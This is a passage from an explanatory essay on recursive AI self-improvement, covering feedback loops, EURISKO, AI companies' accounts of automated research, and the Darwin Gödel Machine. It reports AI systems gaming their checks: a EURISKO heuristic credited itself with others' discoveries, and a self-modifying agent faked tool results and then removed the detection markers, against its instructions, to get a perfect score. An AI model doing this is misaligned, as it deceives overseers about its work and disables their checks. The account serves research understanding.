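For chips, we can estimate how much the designers would have had to change. With a fixed staff, the loop strength was about 0.8. If each 1 percent improvement in chips had also enabled the engineers to do an extra *x* percent of research, the loop strength would have been 0.8 + *x*, and growth would have accelerated for any *x* above 0.2. Better minds could therefore have been enough. But the loop could also have reached a strength of one with the same minds if the problems had not become harder, so the designers' unchanged minds were only part of what held it back.

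The growing difficulty of research could easily carry over to AI. Phil Goetz, another commenter in the debate, argued that knowledge speeds its own growth only as long as it spreads into new fields. He thought steady progress within one field, such as making faster chips or curing cancer, takes exponentially growing resources. An AI that only tries to improve itself stays within one field.

Yudkowsky thought that the evolution of the brain was strong evidence against such diminishing returns. As far as anyone can tell, selection pressure stayed about the same throughout, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. Commenters replied that conditions may have favoured intelligence only temporarily, and that if they hadn't, nobody would exist to ask the question. They also pointed out that many of the changes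 may have enlarged the brain without improving its design. Brain evolution is only indirect evidence about how hard it is for researchers to find better algorithms. The studies of past algorithmic progress are more direct evidence, and they do point to diminishing returns.

### Faster, more numerous and better designers

If AI systems take over from human researchers, they could be faster, more numerous or better at research, and these changes have different effects. Ten thousand researchers working for one year put in as many years of work as a hundred researchers working for a hundred years, but Yudkowsky denied that the larger group could achieve as much. One plausible reason is that much research has to wait for earlier results. Speeding up the hundred researchers would shorten the waiting too, provided their experiments also went faster. But extra time can't always make up for lower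 ability. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a person's, but a chimpanzee can't do in four years what a person does in one.

Chiang makes a similar point about speed by imagining an AI that is as capable as an average programmer but runs a hundred times as fast. In one year it would do a hundred years of work, which at a thousand lines of code a day, a rate he considers prodigious, comes to 36.5 million lines. That is most of the 45 million that supposedly made up Windows XP. But building a smarter AI requires a research breakthrough, and he sees no guarantee that an average programmer would make one, however long she had.

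Chiang also thinks that breakthroughs depend on having many people who learn from one another. James Watson and Francis Crick worked for decades after publishing the structure of DNA in 1953, but other scientists made the later breakthroughs in DNA research. Only one person in several thousand can get a doctorate in physics, so he suspects that it might take several thousand human-level AIs to get one that can do a physicist's job. Innovating as much as humanity does might take close to eight billion of them.

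This last part of his argument is weaker, because programs are much easier to copy than physicists. Once developers have one AI system that can do a physicist's job, they can run a thousand copies without first making millions of mediocre systems. His point about variety still partly holds, because the copies might think too much alike to give one another many new ideas.

In Yudkowsky's scenario of engineers who run on the chips they design, the designers get faster and nothing else about them changes. Chips double in speed every 18 months as the engineers experience time. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so their next 18 months of work take 9 months on the calendar, and the 18 months after that take 4.5. The total approaches a limit:

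18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 36 months

This assumes that the engineers get their faster chips only when a doubling is complete. Yudkowsky's equations let them speed up continuously, with every small improvement. After *y* months of their own time, they run at 2^(*y*/18) times their original speed, so each further month of work takes 1/2^(*y*/18) months on the calendar. Adding up all of this work gives

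∫₀^∞ 2^(−*y*/18) d*y* = 18 / ln 2 ≈ 26 months

| Doubling | Speed-up only after each doubling | Continuous speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| First | 18 months | 13 months |
| Second | 9 months | 6.5 months |
| Third | 4.5 months | 3.2 months |
| Fourth | 2.25 months | 1.6 months |
| All of them | 36 months | 26 months |

The continuous version is shorter because the engineers benefit from the first doubling while they are still working on it. In both versions the speed becomes infinite on a fixed date, which is physically impossible. Yudkowsky said so and added that chip progress would eventually slow and stop.

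Steady doubling in the engineers' own time contributes one to the loop strength, and the engineers' growing speed contributes another, for a total of two. Without the growing staff that chips have needed, the first contribution falls to about 0.8 and the total to 1.8. If the engineers start at the same pace, speed then becomes infinite after about 32 months instead of 26. So this loop still accelerates even if ideas keep getting harder to find at the rate they did for chips.

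This result depends on some very generous assumptions. Yudkowsky put the rest of humanity on the same chips, so that customers and investors speed up along with the engineers. He also gave the engineers robots whose hands and sensors improve as fast as the chips do. Suppose instead that every doubling needed three months of experiments at ordinary speed. No doubling could then take less than three months, and growth would settle down to a fast but steady exponential. A delay that depends only on thinking would matter much less, because engineers running 64 times as fast would get through ten years of being stuck in less than two months.

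Even so, the scenario shows that the effect of faster chips depends heavily on what they speed up. Yudkowsky estimates that faster chips in the engineers' computers would hardly change the pace of progress, but that replacing the engineers' brains with the same chips would increase it in proportion to the chips' speed, if everything else kept up.

### EURISKO, a program that could change its own methods

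The engineers in this scenario are good at their job from the start. EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, started without that skill but could change its own methods.

EURISKO grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program that looked for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM made small changes to the code that defined its existing ideas, using rules of thumb, or heuristics, to choose which changes to try and which results to keep. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM was apparently limited by its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) recalls that AM had seemed to bring superintelligent machines close, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

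The obvious remedy was to let the program work on heuristics as well. *EURISKO*, Lenat's 1983 paper, describes a program of the same name that did this. It stored a heuristic in the same form as any other concept, as a set of labelled slots containing information. Heuristics could therefore examine, change and create other heuristics, including the ones for making heuristics. Lenat even let the program rewrite the procedure that chose what to work on next.

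EURISKO's best-known success was in *Traveller*, a science-fiction war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. It began by randomly changing a fleet that Lenat had supplied. It then simulated battles, compared the winning fleet with the losing one, and turned the differences into new design rules. One of these was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Most players at the 1981 national tournament brought about 20 big ships with huge guns. EURISKO won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

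About every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat reviewed the program's work, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the win and the program 40, and said neither could have won alone.

Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons also used EURISKO to invent three-dimensional microelectronic devices, and *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* reports that three experiments produced some novel designs and design rules. In mathematics, Lenat started EURISKO with about 200 concepts. In some 500 hours it considered about a thousand more and found 200 of them interesting, but only 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the two fields it was exploring. New heuristics also took a lot of work to test, because EURISKO might have to create and test a dozen new concepts to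 find out whether a single heuristic was any good.

The program's deeper changes to itself went worse. According to Lenat, whenever it modified its own control code, it introduced bugs. The program also scored each concept's worth, and one new heuristic soon had almost the highest score possible because it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program found something valuable. Heuristics could change any of the program's code, including any safeguard against this, so Lenat ended up restoring a protected level by putting a small part of the code where they couldn't change it.

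Yudkowsky says EURISKO eventually stalled. One commenter had heard instead that the program never stalled and Lenat merely got bored of supervising it, but on either account it didn't keep improving without him.

Lenat attributed the difficulties partly to the language used to represent a program's concepts and heuristics. AM's mathematical concepts were written in Lisp, a programming language closely tied to mathematics, so a small change to the code often produced another sensible mathematical idea. But a similar change to a heuristic almost always produced something useless or worse. He therefore designed a new language for EURISKO that split each heuristic into dozens of small parts, and small changes to these parts usually made sense. The new language didn't help with the control code, and he blamed this on the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. He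 also suspected that mathematicians had already made most of the easy discoveries in elementary mathematics. The war game, by contrast, had many loopholes that nobody had noticed.

Yudkowsky thought EURISKO lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search. He thought its changes to itself were either blind or the result of some simple rule. Lenat wrote something similar about the control code, and both men thought the program understood too little of what it was changing. Lenat's remedy was to build Cyc, an enormous collection of everyday knowledge that people entered by hand. Yudkowsky considered this a waste of Lenat's time because he thought facts were useless without the mental machinery to apply them. Hanson found Lenat's theory quite plausible and complained that Yudkowsky had ignored it.

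On either explanation, a system can have nearly full access to its own methods and still gain little from it. EURISKO partly met the condition in line 4, since its own research produced some of its heuristics. But most of its changes were bad, and it relied on Lenat to throw many of them out. An AI system must already be fairly good at research to benefit much from being free to change itself.

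## Whether AI that does AI research closes the gap

Current AI models are far better than EURISKO at telling a good change from a bad one, and AI companies already rely on them to write programs and run experiments for later models. Whether this removes the brake on the earlier loops depends on three claims:

1. AI systems take over steps that compilers and chip-design software left to people.
2. What the AI systems achieve makes the next model a better researcher.
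3. This effect is strong enough to compound, so that progress keeps speeding up even if a company adds no staff or computing power.

Each claim can be true without the next. An AI system that writes all of a company's code may make the company's models cheaper to run without making them more capable. A slight improvement in a model's research ability may not be enough to offset problems that keep getting harder.

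Most of the evidence comes from AI companies describing their own work. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that outsiders depend almost entirely on what the companies choose to release.

### How much of the work AI has taken over

Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before it released its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. On the most open-ended programming tasks, Claude succeeded 76 percent of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model judged the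 results.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, is more sceptical of such polls. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines one of Anthropic's risk reports, cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like this.

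An index that Anthropic published in September comes closer than any of these figures to showing who decides what the code is for. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At level 3, AI does large chunks of the work under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. It put more than 90 percent at level 3 or above and no area at level 5. The company used its own models to make these ratings, and "leads" overstates the AI's role at level 4, because somebody else still chooses the assignment.

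OpenAI gives a similar account of its own work in *Research acceleration* (2026), which announces an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) for every day of human work. This ratio is a poor measure of achievement because it also counts the hours agents spend on bad ideas.

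People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Someone intervened at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, but this is weaker evidence that they do little planning than it seems, because a decision takes far fewer words than a program.

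Cunningham and colleagues report mixed results from studies of how well AI does research by itself. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research were rated highly compared with human ones. But *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a range of weaknesses in four attempts at autonomous research. Some were in taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and others were in carrying the ideas out. Four attempts are a very small sample, but they suggest that AI still falls short in carrying out research as well as in choosing its direction.

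Benchmarks don't settle the question either. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much of the work AI does in practice. It proposes other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital, mainly computers. This share should rise if AI replaces researchers, but it would also rise if companies bought more chips for other reasons.

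Anthropic argues that AI can greatly speed up research even if people keep choosing its direction. Ideas that change the field arrive years apart, it says, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. It puts direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure were 5 percent and AI did the other 95 percent instantly, researchers could spend all their time on direction-setting and get 20 times as much done.

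The same calculation applies to the programmer who spends a tenth of her day waiting for the compiler, except that here the tools remove a far larger share of the work. The result supports METR's objection that Anthropic's risk report overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. But the speedup is still limited to a factor of 20. To exceed that, AI would have to get better at choosing research directions, or do its own share of the work better and not just faster.

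### Faster code can run out of room

AI systems have already improved the process that produces them. One example is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for further proposals. Google trains Gemini using kernels, which are small routines that do heavy arithmetic. AlphaEvolve made one of these kernels 23 percent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

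Gemini therefore helped to train Gemini. But if speeding up the kernel by 23 percent cut training time by only 1 percent, the kernel can have taken only about 5 percent of that time, and even reducing its running time to zero would have saved no more than that. Like a compiler's optimised code, the new kernel also has to do the same job as the code it replaces. A model trained with it is ready sooner, but is no better at research unless Google uses the saved time for more training or experiments.

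Anthropic measures this sort of skill with a task that it repeats for every model it releases. Claude is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

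Anthropic warns that the multiple depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is and shouldn't be read as a speedup of real training. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The comparison shows that models became much better at optimising within a year, but not that they could find similar savings in code that experts have already optimised.

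Cunningham and colleagues explain why such gains may cause only a temporary growth spurt. Some algorithms have a low ceiling. If a kernel runs at 50 percent of the best possible efficiency, for example, it can only double. Even without a ceiling, the parts that AI doesn't improve come to dominate. Suppose that training a model takes two steps of 50 hours each, and AI speeds up only one of them:

| Speedup of the first step | Hours for the first step | Hours for both steps | Overall speedup | Overall gain from a further 1% speedup of the first step |
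|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 times | 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 5 | 55 | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 52 times | 1 | 51 | 1.96 | 0.02% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 50 | 2 | 0% |

A 52-fold improvement in half of the work doesn't quite double the speed of the whole. The last column is an elasticity, one of the factors multiplied together to give AI's contribution to the loop strength. It falls by a factor of about 25, so a loop strength that started well above one could end up below it. Progress would pick up again only if AI also began to speed up the other step. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and smaller gains in the basic design of models.

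AI resembles the self-compiling compiler most closely in this kind of work. Both look for a faster way to get a result that somebody has already specified, and both have less to find after each success. But a compiler's search method stays the same until programmers change it, whereas Claude's skill at searching rose sharply from one model to the next. Anthropic's figures give no evidence that the faster training code caused this improvement. The company was also improving its models in many other ways then, and its staff were still directing the work.

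### Better research judgement

A model that chose better experiments would be much less like a compiler. To test whether Claude models could choose better next steps than researchers, Anthropic picked out 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour while working with Claude between January and March 2026. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the AI or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview won 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

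The selection favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement. The company therefore ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. If the models had made the final decisions, they would have corrected some mistakes but also replaced many good decisions with worse ones. The main results are based on 129 moments, so chance alone could shift either result by about 8 percentage points, which makes the direction of the change more reliable than its size.

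In April 2026, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents a whole research project on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 worth of computing power. They proposed their own hypotheses, shared findings with one another and designed every experiment.

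If the two researchers each worked a 40-hour week, the agents had ten times as many hours. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an agent does better per hour than a researcher, but at less than $25 an hour a company can easily afford more agents. The agents' work also differs from a compiler's, because they were looking for a method that behaved differently from existing ones.

But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. The transfer problem matters for the loop because a discovery can make the next model a better researcher only if it works on the model the company is going to train.

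Anthropic expects AI's research judgement to improve as its other abilities have. AI models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles but later got good at both, so judgement may follow. The company admits that it is unclear whether current training methods can produce it. The results on choosing the next step are a reason to take this expectation seriously, but they cover only single decisions within an investigation that somebody else started. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that by November METR had studied the company's internal data and concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his statement in full.

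An AI can get better at AI research without getting better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Self-improvement relies on the narrow ones, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while the models made little progress at messier work. Such a system might raise benchmark scores very well and still miss the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in new surroundings. But it might also find one of these breakthroughs by chance while pursuing a benchmark, and its progress would then extend to other kinds of work.

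### How much each new model would have to help

For progress to accelerate by itself, the loop strength has to be above one. To measure the route through AI, Cunningham and colleagues add a step in the middle, the total research effort, which grows as AI becomes more capable. The condition is then

*d* + *r* × *e* × *k* > 1

where

- *d* is the direct effect of algorithmic efficiency on further improvement,
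- *r* is the effect of research effort on improvement,
- *e* is the effect of AI capability on research effort,
- *k* is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability.

Subtracting *d* from both sides and dividing by 1 − *d*, which is positive as long as the direct effect is below one, gives

[*r* / (1 − *d*)] × *e* × *k* > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call the part in square brackets the return to research. Estimating it doesn't require measuring *r* and *d* separately. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a steady rate, research effort must be growing just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems, so *r* times the growth rate of effort equals (1 − *d*) times the growth rate of efficiency. The return to research is therefore the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. By one 2024 estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples every year. The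 staff of leading AI companies and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.

For *k*, the authors use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. When training compute is about 2.7 times as large (the mathematical constant e), a model typically scores 6.5 points higher. They assume that better algorithms help as much as an equal increase in compute, and they define capability so that this makes *k* equal to 6.5. The effect *e* is then the proportional rise in research effort for each point on the index, and the condition becomes

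1 × *e* × 6.5 > 1, so *e* > 1/6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive. The 15 percent figure makes sense over a single year, when tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points to the index but also uses up so many of the easier ideas that research effort has to triple to keep up the pace. Those 7 points must therefore triple research effort.

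AI has further to go than chips did. If doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, a return of 1 means that the direct effect *d* is about zero for AI. For chips, *d* was 0.8, so chip engineers would have needed only an extra 0.2 percent of research from each 1 percent improvement, whereas AI companies need a full 1 percent. The comparison is loose, because how far *d* is from 1 depends on how you measure each technology, but it shows how quickly AI researchers have had to add effort.

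To estimate how much each point has helped so far, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies at that time had not conclusively shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff put the benefit of AI at about fourfold in 2026. That is a gain of 9 percent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

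*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) independently derives a closely related condition. It divides the boost that each gain in capability gives to research by the rate at which research gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if this number is above one, and dies away if it is below one. The figures of 9 and 15 percent give a reproduction number of about 0.6, compared with 0.2 for Yudkowsky's searching compiler. At 0.6, an extra gain of 1 percent would eventually add up to 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 percent more progress than there would otherwise have been.

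### Why the calibration could be wrong

The 9 percent rests mainly on the fourfold gain from the staff poll, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. That gain also describes only people's work, which is one input to research, so total research effort must have risen by less. If the real gain was twofold, each point brought only about 4 percent. The figures also cover different models, since the poll asked about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

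An average over 16 points can also hide a steep rise at the end. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last 8 points, the recent figure would be about 19 percent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early models of little use to researchers.

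The 15 percent is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list for the largest models and for the whole training process give very different thresholds, even if research effort triples every year in each case:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
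| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate from 2026 is right, the threshold is lower than the 9 percent that Anthropic's staff implied, and self-sustaining acceleration may already have begun. But research effort may be growing much faster than before, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Better algorithms may also need more training compute to show their full benefit, in which case the loop would weaken once compute stopped growing.

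The available data are therefore not enough to calculate which side of the threshold AI research is now on. The calculation does show which figures would settle the question, and the companies could measure most of them, such as how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI agents.

### Whether the pace has picked up

A more direct test is whether AI development has become faster. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling in speed. That same month, OpenAI expected its overall pace of progress to rise more slowly than its output of code and experiments, because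 research has many possible bottlenecks.

Newer evidence points to a larger change. METR published a report on 5 November, after Anthropic let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report's main estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop development from speeding up further.

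This doesn't flatly contradict what Anthropic said in the summer, because the company compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, whereas METR compared it with an earlier period. If AI caused most but not all of a doubling, AI alone made the work less than twice as fast. The apparent rate of progress also depends on which models are counted. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at published models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept to its old rate. The more capable models that Anthropic uses internally don't fit that account.

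Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted some of the most important evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, writing that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercial secrets and help other companies go faster. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, which gave it a reason to want a reputation for rapid progress. But METR reached its own conclusions, and thezvi reports that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so the finding deserves more weight than Anthropic's own figures.

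Even a confirmed doubling wouldn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself because, as Burtsev explains, more staff and computing power can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Conversely, a loop that has just crossed the threshold may amplify gains so slowly at first that nobody can distinguish it from ordinary progress. To tell whether a loop has crossed the threshold, researchers would have to estimate how much each generation of models helps research and how much harder the problems have become, preferably over several generations.

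The best reason to expect a crossing is that AI's contribution is growing quickly. The share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and METR saw no sign of the strong diminishing returns that could cancel out a further rise. But Cunningham and colleagues report that people have often seen the gains shrink quickly when AI systems optimise algorithms by themselves. Better training data may also account for much of the apparent progress in algorithms. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more and more of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

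Published forecasts are of limited help because they address only related questions. In August 2025, METR asked how likely it was that the combined growth rate of computing power and algorithmic efficiency would triple by 2029. The median answer was 20 percent among experts and 8 percent among superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system could autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028 at 60 percent. Such a system would take over the remaining human work in AI development, but its successor might still take at least as long to build as it did.

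If the loop does cross the threshold, the time needed to build each new model will limit how fast gains can multiply. In Burtsev's model, a reproduction number of 1.5 means a small gain can grow by at most half in each development cycle. With a new model every six months, it would grow by a factor of at most 2.25 a year, however much research the company did in between. The reproduction number can also fall below one again as the good ideas within an approach run out, until somebody finds a new approach.

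The industry may cross the threshold more easily than any one company could, because AI companies hire one another's staff, read one another's papers and copy what works. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.6 from their own discoveries and gain another 0.5 from the other's. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they reach 1.1. A calculation based on a single company, such as the one with Anthropic's 9 percent, would leave out the gains from other companies' discoveries.

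## What a fixed measure of success does to a self-improving system

To work out whether AI research is speeding itself up, researchers have to measure how much better each new model is. Cunningham and colleagues use an index of benchmarks for this, and a company choosing between two versions of a model relies on similar scores. Mistakes in the measure matter more than usual in a self-improvement loop, because the version that scores higher helps to produce the next one.

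### What counts as better

If two machine-code translations both do what the source code specifies, the better one runs faster or takes up less memory. Chip designers similarly require a design to match its specification, then compare designs on power use, performance (speed) and silicon area.

These measures are narrow. A fast program may still be useless, and people have to decide how much speed to give up for lower power consumption. But engineers know what the measures mean before they start, and the meaning doesn't change as the designs improve.

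AI developers use several measures of success, but none covers everything they want. Training loss measures how far a model's output is from the target, and it is as well defined as a program's speed. But a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at choosing experiments. Benchmarks are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Reward signals are numbers that determine which outputs training makes more likely. Developers also ask people to judge a model's answers.

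| What improves | Requirement | How developers compare versions | What the comparison leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Preserve the program's meaning | Speed and size of the machine code | Whether the program is useful |
| Chip | Match the specification | Power, performance and area | Whether the specification suits the customer |
| AI model | No complete specification | Training loss, benchmarks, reward signals, human judgement | How much the model speeds up later research |

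Nobody could write a complete specification for "a better researcher", because a researcher has to discover things nobody knows yet and decide which are worth knowing. Existing benchmarks test AI agents on machine-learning engineering, experiments and the replication of published papers. Burtsev points out that these benchmarks measure parts of the loop, but not how improved research ability affects the productivity of later AI development. To measure that directly, a company would have to develop the same successor twice, once with the better researcher and once with the old one.

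### Saturation and Goodhart's law

A fixed measure can stop tracking improvement once systems score near its maximum. If an agent already solves 95 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark, even a vastly better agent can gain only five more. Once several versions solve all 100, their scores no longer help in choosing between them. Many fixed measures don't have a maximum within reach, so they avoid this problem. Engineers counted transistors per chip for decades without reaching one.

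A system can also learn to score well without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once it becomes a target. Suppose a developer tests each version of a coding agent on 100 tasks and always builds on the version that passes the most. Some passes are real solutions, but others are shortcuts, such as code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. A version that puts more effort into finding shortcuts has less left for ordinary programming.

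| Version | Real solutions | Shortcuts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| 3 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| 4 | 35 | 55 | 90 |

At first the score is a good guide, since real solutions rise along with it. After version 2, the score rises from 60 to 90 while real solutions fall from 55 to 35, below version 1's total. If the agent rewrites its own code, the damage carries over to version 5, because the version with the weakest real skills writes it. The developer sees only the last column and thinks the loop is working well.

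### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such a proof is impossible in practice for most changes to real AI software. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a test. Its system rewrites its own code and uses a programming benchmark to check whether the new version is better.

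The system starts with one simple agent, a language model with code that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Keeping lower-scoring agents turned out to be useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their parents. The language model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same throughout.

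Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0 to 50.0 percent on SWE-bench, which tests agents on fixing real problems in open-source Python projects. It rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and began making several attempts at a task, with a model picking the best one.

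Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Its gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving agents. Much of the gain also carried over to other settings. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 percent for the original agent. The agent that had evolved on Polyglot did less well elsewhere, scoring only 24.5 percent on SWE-bench.

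The Polyglot figures also show a mild form of Goodhart's law without any cheating. During the search, the best agent scored 38.0 percent on a sample of 50 tasks, but only 30.7 percent on the full benchmark. The original agent scored about 14 percent on both. Nearly a third of the apparent gain therefore disappeared on the full benchmark, probably because the highest of many scores on a small sample is partly luck.

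In a separate experiment, the system did cheat. The language model sometimes wrote out a command and an invented result without running anything, and could then claim that its code had passed tests that were never run. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Whenever an agent used a tool, its code put special markers in the log, and the scoring program treated any markers in the model's own text as a sign that the model was imitating a tool. One agent made honest progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another removed the markers, although its instructions said not to change them, and got a perfect score after only two modifications in its line of descent. The model could still invent results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them.

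The agents couldn't see the scoring program while they modified themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that this sort of cheating happened more often when the agents could see the program. Hiding it didn't stop the cheating, because the agents could still edit the code containing the markers the program relied on. A EURISKO heuristic exploited the same kind of access when it credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

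### Better scores and better descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that does better on programming benchmarks is also better at modifying itself. This is plausible, since self-modification is programming too, but later work shows that the agent with the highest benchmark score isn't always the best at modifying itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, reports that a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine uses a measure of all the agents descended from a given one. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* that this helps because an agent's own success rate is a poor predictor of what its descendants achieve.

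In the original system, people had also written the procedure that told agents where to look for improvements. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) let the agents rewrite this procedure as well, and they added a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The researchers then took agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and moved them to a new field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics. The improved procedure was still useful there. But the language models, the tasks and the evaluation methods stayed fixed, and the researchers don't claim to show self-accelerating improvement.

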